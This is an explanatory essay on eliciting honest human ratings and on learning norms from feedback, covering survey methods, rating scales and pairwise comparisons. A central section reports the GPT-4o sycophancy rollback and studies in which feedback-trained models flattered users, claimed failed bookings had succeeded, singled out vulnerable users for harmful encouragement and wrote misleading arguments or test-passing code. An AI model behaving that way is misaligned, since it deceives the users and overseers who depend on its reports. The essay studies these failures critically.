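**A list experiment** hides each person's answer inside a total. One randomly chosen group sees a few harmless statements and reports how many they agree with, but not which ones. Another group does the same with a sensitive statement added to the list. The difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share of people who agree with the sensitive statement.

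Suppose the delivery company does this with 800 drivers, 400 in each group. The first group sees three statements about vans, parking and working hours, and agrees with 1.6 of them on average. The second group also sees "It is fine to roll through the stop sign at the quiet junction" and agrees with 2.2 statements on average. Then

2.2 − 1.6 = 0.6,

so about 60% of the drivers privately approve of rolling through. If only 30% had said so on named forms, half of the approval would have been hidden.

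The calculation assumes that the extra statement doesn't change how people respond to the other three, and that people count honestly. The method also doesn't protect people whose total reveals their answer. A driver who agrees with all four statements has to report a 4, which shows that she approves of rolling through. Researchers should therefore choose the harmless statements so that few people will agree with all of them or none of them.

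List experiments also need many people, because the harmless statements add noise. If the totals in each group have a standard deviation of 0.9, the 60% estimate has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Asking all 800 drivers directly would reduce the margin to about 3 points, but the estimate itself could be wrong. Waymo released ratings for 479 moments with three trajectories each, and a list experiment of this size for every trajectory would take more than 1.1 million answers. The method is better suited to checking a few important behaviours than to rating a whole dataset.

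Bursztyn and colleagues checked their national survey with a list experiment. They estimated support for women working outside the home at 80%, compared with 82% when they asked directly, so the men don't seem to have hidden their views much in the anonymous survey. But with around 730 men in each group, the margin of error was probably several points, and the experiment could have missed a small amount of hiding.

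**Randomised response**, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, protects people with chance. In one version, each driver secretly rolls a die. If it shows 1 or 2, she answers "I approve" whatever she thinks, and otherwise she answers honestly. Nobody can tell whether her "I approve" came from her or from the die. If t is the share who really approve, the share who say so will be

1/3 + (2/3)t.

If 73.3% say "I approve", t is 60%. This estimate assumes that people follow the instructions. A nervous driver might refuse to say "I approve" even when the die roll requires it. If one driver in ten never said "I approve", whatever their real view, the estimate would fall to 49%.

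**Prelec's truth serum**, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004 as the "Bayesian truth serum", pays people for honesty without checking what they really think. Each person gives an opinion and predicts how many others will share it. The payment for the opinion depends on

log(actual share who give this answer / predicted share).

An answer earns more if it turns out to be more common than people predicted. A second payment rewards accurate predictions. With the averages from Riyadh, "agree" would score log(0.87/0.63), or about 0.32, and "disagree" would score log(0.13/0.37), or about −1.05. (Prelec uses a different kind of average for the predictions, so these figures are approximate.)

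This rewards honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence about others. Someone who holds an opinion will usually expect it to be more common than other people predict, and so expects to earn the most by stating it. The Riyadh data fit this pattern, since men who supported women working outside the home guessed that 18.7 of the other 29 men did too, while opponents guessed that 13.4 did.

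Prelec's proof assumes a very large number of raters who start from the same beliefs, update them rationally, and expect each other to be honest. The payment also has to matter more to them than whatever made them hide their opinion, and the delivery driver won't risk her job for a few dollars. If the task were repeated and the scores showed that "agree" paid better, even men who disagreed would have a reason to say it.

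Anonymity is the only one of these methods that is both cheap and able to get an honest rating from each rater for each clip. Researchers could use the other methods to check how well anonymity works on a sample of behaviours where people seem likely to hide their views.

### From private approval to sincere endorsement

A rater can honestly approve of something they would condemn if they knew more. In an early experiment that Amodei and colleagues described in 2017, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand learning to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only between the camera and the ball but seemed to be holding it, and the raters approved. An anonymous form wouldn't have helped, since the raters weren't hiding anything. People can also honestly approve of an answer because it flatters them.

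Supplying the missing facts is an obvious remedy, but someone has to decide which facts are relevant. The hedge and the schoolchildren are clearly relevant to judging the delivery driver. It is harder to say whether a man judging women's employment should know that 87% of his neighbours support it. He needs that figure if the question is what the community approves of, but if the question is what he thinks is right, it might only put pressure on him to agree.

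Among the 65 men in the Saudi experiment who had opposed women working outside the home, seeing the figure appeared to double the share who chose the job service, from about 11% to 22%, though with so few men this difference was not statistically significant. Bursztyn and colleagues note that the information might have changed these men's minds, or the men might have kept their opinions and acted differently because they cared what others thought of them. Only a change of mind would count as a change in what they sincerely endorse. We can't tell which happened, because the researchers didn't ask the men for their own opinions again after showing them the figure.

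Endorsement also has to hold up after reflection. To test this, a designer could ask for a private rating, give the rater the relevant facts and the best arguments on each side, and ask again a few weeks later. Ratings that stayed the same would be better evidence of endorsement than first impressions, though some raters might just remember their earlier answer and want to be consistent. This process would be far too slow to use for every clip.

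### Approval as evidence about norms

So even the best ratings will contain mistakes. In *Learning Normativity*, Abram Demski (2020) argues that a learner should therefore treat approval as evidence about what is correct, not as a gold standard, a measurement assumed to be true and used to judge everything else.

Demski's main example is language. People make mistakes when they speak and write, so correct usage isn't simply whatever is common. Fluent speakers can usually recognise a mistake, but they sometimes misjudge. They can also state some rules of grammar, though nobody has a complete list and most of the rules have exceptions. Yet children learn to speak correctly from this mixture of examples, corrections and rules, and some end up speaking better than their teachers. Demski thinks norms in general are like this. Behaviour, approval and explicit rules all give evidence about what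 the norms are, but any of them can be wrong.

A learner could handle this by treating each rating as limited evidence. Suppose raters call a behaviour "bad" 80% of the time when it is unacceptable and 30% of the time when it is fine. A "bad" rating then multiplies the odds that the behaviour is unacceptable by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7. If the learner was 90% sure that rolling through the quiet junction was fine, one bad rating would reduce this to 77%, and five independent ones would reduce it to about 6%. A learner that took a rating of 0.3 as the answer would ignore everything it had learned before.

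This still depends on knowing how reliable the raters are, and Demski wants the learner to be able to revise that too. It might discover that his feedback gets worse just before lunch, or that people who call something "weird" sometimes mean "unusual" and sometimes "bad". In the junction example, the learner might find out that all five raters were employees whose boss would read the forms. If such raters say "bad" 90% of the time whether or not the behaviour is acceptable, their ratings contain no information, and the learner should go back to being 90% sure that rolling is fine. That conclusion would be wrong in this case because of the schoolchildren, but the five ratings were no evidence of the danger. A method that had already turned the ratings into fixed weights couldn't make this correction.

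The learner needs some basis for deciding which ratings to distrust. If people tell it which ones, their advice is feedback too and could be wrong. If it learns how to interpret their advice, it needs a way to judge whether it has learned this well, and so on without end. Demski recognises this regress and proposes that the learner should learn at every level at once and share what it learns between levels. For instance, a general preference for simple explanations could be useful at every level.

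Jérémy, Adam Shimi and Joe Collman reviewed the proposal in the style of academic peer review, and they doubt that this removes the need for a fixed starting point. They ask what would give feedback on how the learner applies its preference for simplicity. A learner that examines itself could stop the regress, but its conclusions would depend heavily on its initial beliefs, and two such learners might settle on different norms. They also object that language has no single correct usage, since journalism and fiction follow different rules. Driving norms vary too, and a manoeuvre people expect in one city may be rude in another.

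Demski had already accepted part of this objection in *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* (2021), where he agrees that a learner can't avoid all assumptions. He argues that designers who specify exactly what the learner should maximise assume much more than they intend to. They mean to describe good behaviour only roughly, but the learner treats their specification as exact. On this view the learner can start from an assumption, as long as later feedback can overturn it.

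This is a reasonable reply, but it doesn't show that feedback would correct a bad starting point. A learner that began by distrusting the people who disagreed with it could dismiss every correction they offered. Demski says the system has to start out interpreting feedback in a benign way, and his first sketch of a method doesn't yet let it reinterpret feedback as he wants.

A designer with ratings to use this year will need something more modest. Balagopalan and colleagues recommend collecting judgements under carefully chosen conditions, even though this costs much more than reusing existing labels. A small set of informed judgements, given in private and repeated after a delay, could show how ordinary ratings tend to go wrong. If it showed that raters who can't see the crossing are too lenient about rolled stops, for example, the designer could lower the ordinary ratings of rolled stops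 at junctions with hidden crossings. The careful judgements would be the standard for correcting the rest, though the designer could still replace them if better ones became available.

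## When users' approval rewarded flattery: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT users can press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under any answer. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it then used in ChatGPT, after training it partly on these ratings. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them when it shouldn't have. Many users seem to have honestly liked the answers. People pressing a button in a private chat have little reason to hide what they think, so this was not preference falsification.

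### What OpenAI changed and what its tests showed

OpenAI explained the episode briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that April, and in more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025. To update GPT-4o, OpenAI first fine-tunes a model on examples of ideal answers, then uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, along with changes to the model's memory of users and fresher training data.

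Before release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations. The small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it, but some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had not explicitly asked its testers to look for sycophancy, and none of its release tests measured it. OpenAI weighed the users' approval against the testers' unease and released the update.

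The A/B test was a weak check on a model trained this way. It counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which training had also used as a reward signal, so a model that had learned to get thumbs-ups by flattering people would have done well. The test also used side-by-side comparisons, but these evidently did not reveal the problem either.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was validating users' doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

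OpenAI promised to test future models for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and to consider an extra trial phase for volunteers. The April account adds that OpenAI would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" when using feedback. OpenAI did not promise in either account to stop training on thumbs data.

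### What OpenAI knew and what it suspected

OpenAI reports the timeline, the new reward signal and the test results as fact, but its explanation of the cause is much more tentative. It said its early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they "may have played a part in tipping the scales". It believed that the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had likely amplified the shift. Neither of OpenAI's accounts reports retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would have shown how much that signal mattered.

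An invented example shows how changes that look fine separately can cause trouble together. A user asks whether to send an angry message to a friend. The primary signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.7, while 60% of users would give the candid answer a thumbs-up and 75% the flattering one. If w is the weight on user feedback, the total reward is

(1 − w) × primary score + w × share of thumbs-ups.

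The candid answer gets a higher reward than the flattering one as long as w is below 0.4. Suppose w starts at 0.2 and two separate changes each raise it by 0.15. With either change alone, the candid answer still gets the higher reward, 0.73 to about 0.72. With both, w is 0.5 and the flattering answer gets the higher reward, 0.725 to 0.7.

The accounts also leave it unclear how new this use of thumbs data was. The April account describes it as a regular part of how OpenAI teaches its models, while the May account describes an additional signal introduced with this update. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, understood it to be the first time OpenAI had added a reward of this kind, and called including thumbs-up data at all "risky". OpenAI defends the signal as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

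Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Later work makes this explanation more plausible. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on messages from invented users who made doubtful claims. Placing a profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

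### Why flattery grows when a model learns from approval

A chatbot trained on ratings can change its answers to please the rater, whereas the driver recorded at the quiet junction won't drive differently next time. Thumbs ratings make this likely because the person giving the rating is the one being flattered. Users also usually rate an answer before acting on it, so they don't yet know whether the advice was good. And they see only their own conversation, so they can't tell that the model calls everyone's business plan brilliant.

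Suppose 10% of answers are flattering, and users approve of flattering and candid answers at the rates above. Weighting a fixed set of human-written answers by these ratings raises the share of flattery to 12%. Repeatedly rating the model's own answers and retraining on them, the process that compounded the raters' mistake about overtaking the cyclist, raises it to 51% after ten rounds and 91% after twenty. Reinforcement learning also raises the share of flattery, though in smaller steps, and it can reinforce kinds of flattery absent from the human-written answers.

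### Models trained on simulated users

Researchers had shown this in simulations before the GPT-4o update. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings. The researchers used KTO to train the model on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, let the new version talk to the simulated users, and repeated the process.

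Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When users said they wanted to take drugs or commit violence, the model learned to encourage them. When a ticket-booking tool failed, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, because users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it. It also learned to leave out the drawbacks of risky choices and to agree with political opinions, however extreme.

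In one experiment, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify these users from their background information and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A company would have trouble noticing this in its average approval rating. If approval among those 2% rose from 20% to 90%, the average would rise by 1.4 percentage points, which would look like a small improvement. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also found no difference between this model and the original.

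The researchers set up the simulated users to approve of harmful answers, so the experiment shows what training does if such users exist but can't show how many there are. The background information also described the vulnerable users as gullible or dependent, which made them easy to find, although Williams and colleagues report that the result holds without such descriptions. They got similar results with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. All of these models are small and dated by 2026 standards.

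### Wrong answers that became more convincing

For *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) recruited 35 people to judge answers to questions about long passages and 10 students to judge computer programs. The evaluators had three minutes for each answer or ten minutes for each program, and earned more for correct verdicts. They judged outputs from models before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which was which.

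| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general user preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy hardly improved. On the questions, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. On the programming task, they wrote tangled programs that failed the full set of tests but passed the few that evaluators tried. A model trained instead on true correctness misled people far less often when it was wrong.

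*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later reanalysis on ICLR Blogposts, casts doubt on the cause. Aaryan Chandna and Lukas Fluri wrote it, advised by Micah Carroll, who also worked on the simulated-user study. They examined the original study's code and found that it cut the passages so short that the model lacked the information to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward model was never given the passages, so it could reward a plausible argument but could not check it. The original study's first author told them that this was deliberate and reflected the limited information that human judges have. They reply that the paper never mentions it.

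They then reran the second setup in the table with a newer model, the full passages and other changes to make it more realistic. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They did not rerun the other two setups or repeat the human study, so the finding that people accepted more wrong answers still stands. But the ICLR Blogposts critique makes it much less likely that ordinary training on annotators' preferences has such a large effect. Together, the two studies suggest that the result depends heavily on what the reward model can check, since the trained model learned to sound right when the reward model couldn't see the passage and became more accurate when it could.

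### People who preferred flattering advice

More recent studies examined the people being flattered. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported two experiments with 1,604 participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) added a third experiment in a *Science* paper with the same title, bringing the total to 2,405 participants.

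They first measured how 11 language models respond to people describing their own behaviour. The models endorsed what people had done 49% more often than human advisers did. The models sided with the writer 51% of the time on 2,000 Reddit posts where the forum's community had decided the writer was in the wrong.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined they had written such a post and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other. The table shows how much higher or lower people's answers were, on seven-point scales, after the sycophantic reply.

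| Experiment | Participants | Felt in the right | Willing to repair the conflict | Rated quality of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined, varying the warmth of the reply | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
| Imagined, varying its stated source | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

The replies that people rated more highly also made them less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI system lowered their trust in it but did not reduce its effect on their judgement.

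The experiments had no neutral reply, so they can't show whether participants liked flattery, disliked criticism, or both. This hardly matters for training, because either preference gives flattering answers the higher score. A bigger problem is that nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts, and the researchers had deliberately asked for ambiguous ones. Some participants who became less willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. The imagined conflicts are better evidence on this point, because outsiders had already judged the writer to be at fault.

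Cheng and colleagues also didn't ask participants weeks later whether they still thought the advice was good. The gap between approval and sincere endorsement is therefore an inference. It is a reasonable one, because someone who learned that most outsiders blamed them would probably think less of a reply that had said they were right.

### Comparisons can reward agreement too

Pairwise comparison removes errors that affect both answers equally, such as a rater's habit of giving everything a high score, but it can't remove the effect of flattery when only one answer flatters the rater.

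Sharma and colleagues found signs of this in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They described pairs of answers from a standard preference dataset using 23 features, then estimated how each feature affected which answer people chose. Other things being equal, people somewhat favoured answers that matched the user's beliefs. They also favoured truthful answers.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated appropriate from inappropriate agreement in three preference datasets. An automated grader scored how much each answer agreed with the user. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which people preferred the answer that agreed more, minus the share in which they preferred the one that agreed less.

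| Dataset | Who compares the answers | Gap, all claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users of an open website | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers imagining that they wrote the request | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it comes from cases where the user was right. But on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own messages, the preference was strongest when users made invalid claims about morality or relationships. This fits the idea that people judge badly when an answer flatters them. However, the datasets differ in their questions and instructions too, and the two answers on Chatbot Arena usually come from different models, so the more agreeable answer may have been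 better in other ways.

The GPT-4o example suggests that even a weak preference can have a large effect after enough training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the earlier evidence on this as mostly observational. It was often unclear from those studies whether sycophancy had grown because of the learned reward, the training algorithm or both.

### Asking later, asking someone else and showing the outcome

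OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction should help when users eventually discover the problem. A traveller who turns up at the airport without a ticket will regret giving the chatbot a thumbs-up. But someone who took flattering advice about a quarrel may never hear the other side, and could be just as pleased with the advice a month later. Measuring satisfaction by whether people come back could make matters worse. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants were about 13% more likely to say they would return to the sycophantic model.

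Third-party raters don't have their pride at stake. The Reddit community often blamed writers whom the models had excused. Williams and colleagues point out that third parties are also harder to manipulate individually, because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate it. But third parties hear only one side of a quarrel, and the evaluators in the experiment on passages and programs accepted many wrong answers even with nothing personal at stake.

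Automated third-party judges have had mixed results. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking task the model switched from lying about failed bookings to talking users out of travelling, which GPT-4o-mini was less likely to catch. Adding ordinary safety data improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to fix its behaviour, even when that data made up 75% of the training set.

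An automated judge can also introduce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour agreement. They trained a small model using judges told either to emphasise these values or to play them down. Emphasising them raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points compared with playing them down. Randomly chosen values raised it in some cases and lowered it in others, so the wording of the judge's instructions affects the result.

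The most direct remedy is to let people see how the advice turned out before they rate it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with chatbots that advised simulated customers on shopping, restaurants and courses. The chatbot could see every detail of three options, while the customer had to ask. Customers scored 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying something that didn't meet their requirement, and between 0 and 1 for buying a suitable option, with the full point for the cheapest suitable one. A language model played the customer and compared pairs of conversations, supplying 10,000 comparisons to train each chatbot.

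When the simulated customer judged the conversation as soon as it ended, satisfaction rose during training while the true score fell below zero. In one case, the customer wanted a television with 8K resolution. None of the three options had it, but the trained chatbot claimed that two did. The customer made these judgements by comparing pairs of answers, but that did not prevent the deception.

In the other version, a language model simulated what happened after the purchase, and the customer saw the simulated outcome before comparing the conversations. Satisfaction and the true score then rose together, and the chatbot told the customer that no television met the requirement. Liang and colleagues argue that this works even if the simulation makes mistakes. Their reason is that the simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot said, so the chatbot can't improve its rating by raising false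 hopes. They also report that their method improved both satisfaction and actual results in a study with real people.

This remedy suits purchases, because the customer soon finds out whether the product meets a stated need. It would have exposed the false booking, but it would help less with a chatbot that talks people out of travelling, because those people never learn what the trip would have been like.

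Seeing how each clip ended can also mislead raters about rare dangers. Suppose one rolled stop in 10,000 injures someone. A set of 479 clips of rolled stops, matching the number of moments for which Waymo released ratings, would have a 95% chance of containing no injuries, and raters who saw no injuries would have reason to think that rolling a stop is harmless. To judge such behaviour, they need to know how often it causes harm across many drives, which they can't learn from the outcome of a single clip.

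## Ratings and pairwise comparisons tested against each other

Scoring clips one at a time can show whether each is acceptable, but the scores are hard to combine when raters use the scale differently. Comparing clips in pairs doesn't show whether either is acceptable. With either method, a rater who doesn't know how often rolled stops injure people can misjudge them.

### What comparisons leave open

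Most methods that learn from comparisons, including DPO, assume a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If clips A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, a rater prefers A with probability

exp(r_A) / [exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)] = σ(r_A − r_B),

where σ turns any number into a probability, as before. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* that comparisons can therefore identify only the differences between rewards.

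In the earlier example, driving straight through a stop sign was worth −10, rolling through −4 and stopping 0. Adding 12 to each gives 2, 8 and 12. The differences stay the same, so both sets of rewards predict the same comparisons. A designer therefore can't tell from any number of comparisons whether driving straight through is terrible or all three are fine.

Adding a point per second to the reward leaves comparisons between equally long clips unchanged. This makes no difference when the car is choosing between three ways to pass one sign, but when the car can affect how long a trip lasts, it gives the car a reason to prolong the trip. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, regularly rescaled their learned rewards to average zero. That is a sensible convention, but it makes a reward of zero mean "average for these clips"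 rather than "barely acceptable".

Comparisons do give some information about the size of a difference. If 88% of raters prefer one clip, the model sets its reward 2 points higher than the other's, and if 98% do, 3.9 points higher. But this gap measures how reliably people choose one clip over the other, not how much the difference matters. Almost everyone would prefer a smooth full stop to a jerky one, and a jerky one to hitting a cyclist, so the two comparisons could produce similar reward gaps even though the second difference matters far more.

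The problem gets worse when raters never compare some clips with each other. Suppose they compare driving through at full speed only with rolling through, and a jerky stop only with a smooth one. In each pair, 88% prefer the second clip. All three sets of rewards below fit these answers equally well.

| Clip | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | −10 | 0 | 5 |
| Rolling through | −8 | 2 | 7 |
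| Jerky stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smooth stop | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A car that maximises the first set stops smoothly. With the second set it has no reason to prefer stopping to rolling, and with the third it always rolls. Labelling each clip "acceptable" or "unacceptable" would rule out the last two sets. Comparing the rolled stop with the jerky one would also rule them out if most raters preferred the jerky stop, but it wouldn't show whether the jerky stop was acceptable.

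Real data have a similar structure, because developers usually compare answers to the same prompt or plans for the same moment. A reward model can connect separate pairs through features they share, but only features that differ within a pair affect the fit. If both clips in every pair come from the same street, the comparisons can't show whether the car should have avoided the street with the school.

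### When raters use the scale differently

Suppose two raters agree completely about driving, but one only gives scores from 6 to 10 and the other only from 1 to 5. The lenient rater gives rolled stops 6 and full stops 10, while the strict one gives them 1 and 5. Pooling their scores ranks the lenient rater's worst clips above the strict rater's best.

If both raters score every clip, rolled stops average 3.5 and full stops 7.5, which matches the order both raters gave. In a large dataset, however, each clip usually goes to only a few raters. If the lenient rater scores 95% of the rolled stops and 5% of the full ones, and the strict rater scores the rest, rolled stops average 5.75 and full stops 5.25, so rolling ranks higher even though both raters prefer stopping. Assigning clips at random would prevent this on average, but a single rolled stop could still get a 1 or a 6 depending on who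 rated it.

An obvious correction is to subtract each rater's average score. This works if all the raters see a similar mix of clips. But if one rater sees only bad driving and gives it 2s and 4s, the correction turns these into −1 and +1, and the less bad clips look better than average. This loses the information about acceptability that the scores were supposed to provide. It is better to have every rater score the same few clips, which shows how each rater uses the scale.

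People use rating scales very differently. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, a 2026 paper on learning from ratings, participants chose how many levels to use, and their choices ranged from 4 to 12. Some put only one clip in a level. The researchers trained separate reward models for each person, so they never had to combine the scales.

### Experiments with simulated raters

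The broadest comparison of formats used no human raters. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, tested six kinds of feedback in ten simulated environments, including three driving tasks:

- **Ratings:** a score from 1 to 10 for a short segment of behaviour.
- **Comparisons:** which of two segments is better.
- **Demonstrations:** an example of expert behaviour.
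- **Corrections:** a better version of what the agent did.
- **Descriptions:** a value for a whole group of similar situations and actions.
- **Descriptive preferences:** which of two such groups is better.

A program with access to the true reward generated all the feedback. For each kind of feedback, the researchers trained a reward model on about 10,000 items, then trained agents on the learned rewards. Other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons across the environments. The two descriptive kinds generally did best, although demonstrations did better in a swimming task. When the researchers added errors to the feedback, reward models trained on ratings or comparisons lost more accuracy than those trained on descriptions.

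Of the six, descriptions come closest to stating a norm, such as "rolling through stop signs is bad". But the program could calculate each group's average reward exactly, which no person could do, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions would be difficult to collect from people.

The simulation also made ratings easier to use than they are in practice. One program gave every score on a scale of ten equal intervals, with random errors, so the experiment couldn't reproduce the conflict between the lenient rater and the strict one. The simulation made comparisons easier too, because the program left out pairs with nearly equal rewards. The results are good evidence that learning algorithms don't need comparisons, but they don't show which format people use more reliably.

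R4, the method introduced in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, also did well with simulated raters. The researchers compared it with an earlier rating method and three methods that learn from comparisons, on six tasks in which simulated bodies stand, walk or run. R4 learned significantly faster than all four methods in three tasks and reached significantly higher final returns in four tasks. Each method got the same number of judgements, but a comparison involves watching two clips, so the comparison methods would have needed twice as much viewing.

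R4 learns only from the order of the ratings. It takes one clip from each level and trains the reward model to rank them correctly, so adding a constant to every clip's total reward doesn't affect training. The earlier method rescales the predicted totals so that the lowest in the data is 0 and the highest is 1, which also cancels any constant. This method estimates where "bad" ends and "good" begins, but uses these boundaries only to fit the reward model. Under both methods, the agent's rewards rank good clips above bad ones but don't indicate where acceptable behaviour starts.

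These experiments therefore test whether ratings are an efficient way to collect an ordering, but not the main reason to prefer ratings when teaching norms, which is that a rater can reject every option.

Wu, White and colleagues (2025) use the levels more directly in *RbRL2.0*. They push the agent away from the behaviour in every level except the highest, and push it most strongly away from behaviour in the lowest. They report better performance than the original rating method in three simulated environments. But on a scale from "very bad" to "very good", this treats "good" behaviour as a failure. If raters called a smooth stop "very good" and a slightly hesitant one "good", the car would learn to avoid the hesitant stop even though nobody objected to it.

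### Experiments with people

White, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced the earlier rating method in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* and tested it with twenty participants, who taught a simulated body to run, swim or do a backflip. Each participant spent 30 minutes labelling single clips as good or bad and another 30 minutes choosing between two clips at a time, with the two tasks in random order. The clips lasted one to two seconds.

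Participants gave about 14.0 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons, and White and colleagues conclude that ratings are easier and more efficient. People got through more clips per minute when comparing, because 8.7 comparisons involve 17.4 clips. But a good/bad label and a choice between two clips each carry at most one bit of information, so at these rates raters could supply about 60% more information per minute.

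In running and swimming, agents trained on ratings did about as well as those trained on comparisons, or better. Each task had only seven participants, and one person's ratings produced a very poor runner. When White and colleagues compared only the three best participants for each task, ratings had a clearer lead, but this is weaker evidence because those participants were chosen by their results. In questionnaires, people found ratings less demanding and less frustrating than comparisons, but liked the two formats equally.

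More than two rating levels might have helped. In a separate test, one of the researchers rated clips of the runner on scales with two to eight levels, and three to seven worked better than two or eight. With simulated ratings, the best number of levels depended on the task, and extra levels made a four-legged robot perform worse.

In the version published at a 2026 machine-learning conference, R4's human study had eight participants, who each gave 100 ratings on one or both of two tasks. R4 learned faster and achieved higher returns from these ratings than White and colleagues' method did (p < 0.006). It also did almost as well with human ratings as with simulated ones, even though people often gave different ratings to clips with similar true rewards. But the participants made no comparisons, so the study can't show that ratings work better than comparisons when the feedback comes from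 people.

An older study of language models, *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), seems to show that ratings and pairwise comparisons give very different results. The study used 500 pairs of answers written by a small model. Thirteen people scored single answers from 1 to 7, while another 13 chose between the answers in each pair or called them equal. The researchers then checked whether the higher-scored answer was also the one people chose.

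| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both formats gave the same result | 40.6% |
| Equal scores, but a preference when compared | 27.5% |
| Different scores, but equal when compared | 17.5% |
| Opposite preferences | 14.2% |

Bansal and colleagues report that ratings and pairwise comparisons disagreed on about 60% of pairs of answers. Three quarters of those disagreements involved a tie in one format. But among the pairs where both formats showed a preference, the preferences were opposite about a third of the time.

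Much of this disagreement may come from different people using each format. Bansal and colleagues compared one person's comparisons with the verdicts of three others, giving half a point when only one side called the answers equal, and found that agreement was 62.7%. Scoring the table in the same way gives 63.1%, so the two formats agreed about as well as different people did within one format. The calculations aren't exactly equivalent, because the table combines several people's judgements on both sides, which should reduce noise and raise agreement. Some effect of format probably remains, but it is much smaller than 60% suggests.

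The researchers also had GPT-3.5, a language model, judge the answers in both formats, and its judgements disagreed on 58% of pairs. Differences between people can't explain this, because the same judge used both formats. In another test on 500 pairs, showing both answers together changed even their scores from 1 to 7, and the preferences implied by these scores differed from those implied by separate scores 58% of the time.

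One of their examples suggests why the format might matter for norms. People comparing two answers preferred a dense one because the other seemed dull. People scoring the answers separately marked the dense one down, partly because it seemed not to follow the instructions. People who see only one answer have to judge it against a standard, but with two they can choose the more appealing one. A single example is weak evidence, but this explanation would be easy to test by mixing rule-breaking clips with dull, lawful ones.

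The format also affected how well the trained models seemed to do. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people judged the results by comparison, the reward model trained on comparisons raised the win rate against a stronger language model by 11.2 percentage points, and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people scored the answers instead, the gains were 4.3 points with the comparison-trained model and 5.0 with the ratings-trained one. The difference under scoring is tiny, but the difference under comparison shows how a developer could overestimate the benefit of training on comparisons by also using them for evaluation.

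### Adding demonstrations

Demonstrations can help an agent reach behaviour worth comparing. Ibarz and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine Atari games. Each agent first imitated human players. Judges then compared clips of its play, each about 1.7 seconds long, and the agent trained on a reward function learned from up to 6,800 comparisons. In most runs the judge was a program with access to the game score, but human contractors made the comparisons in others.

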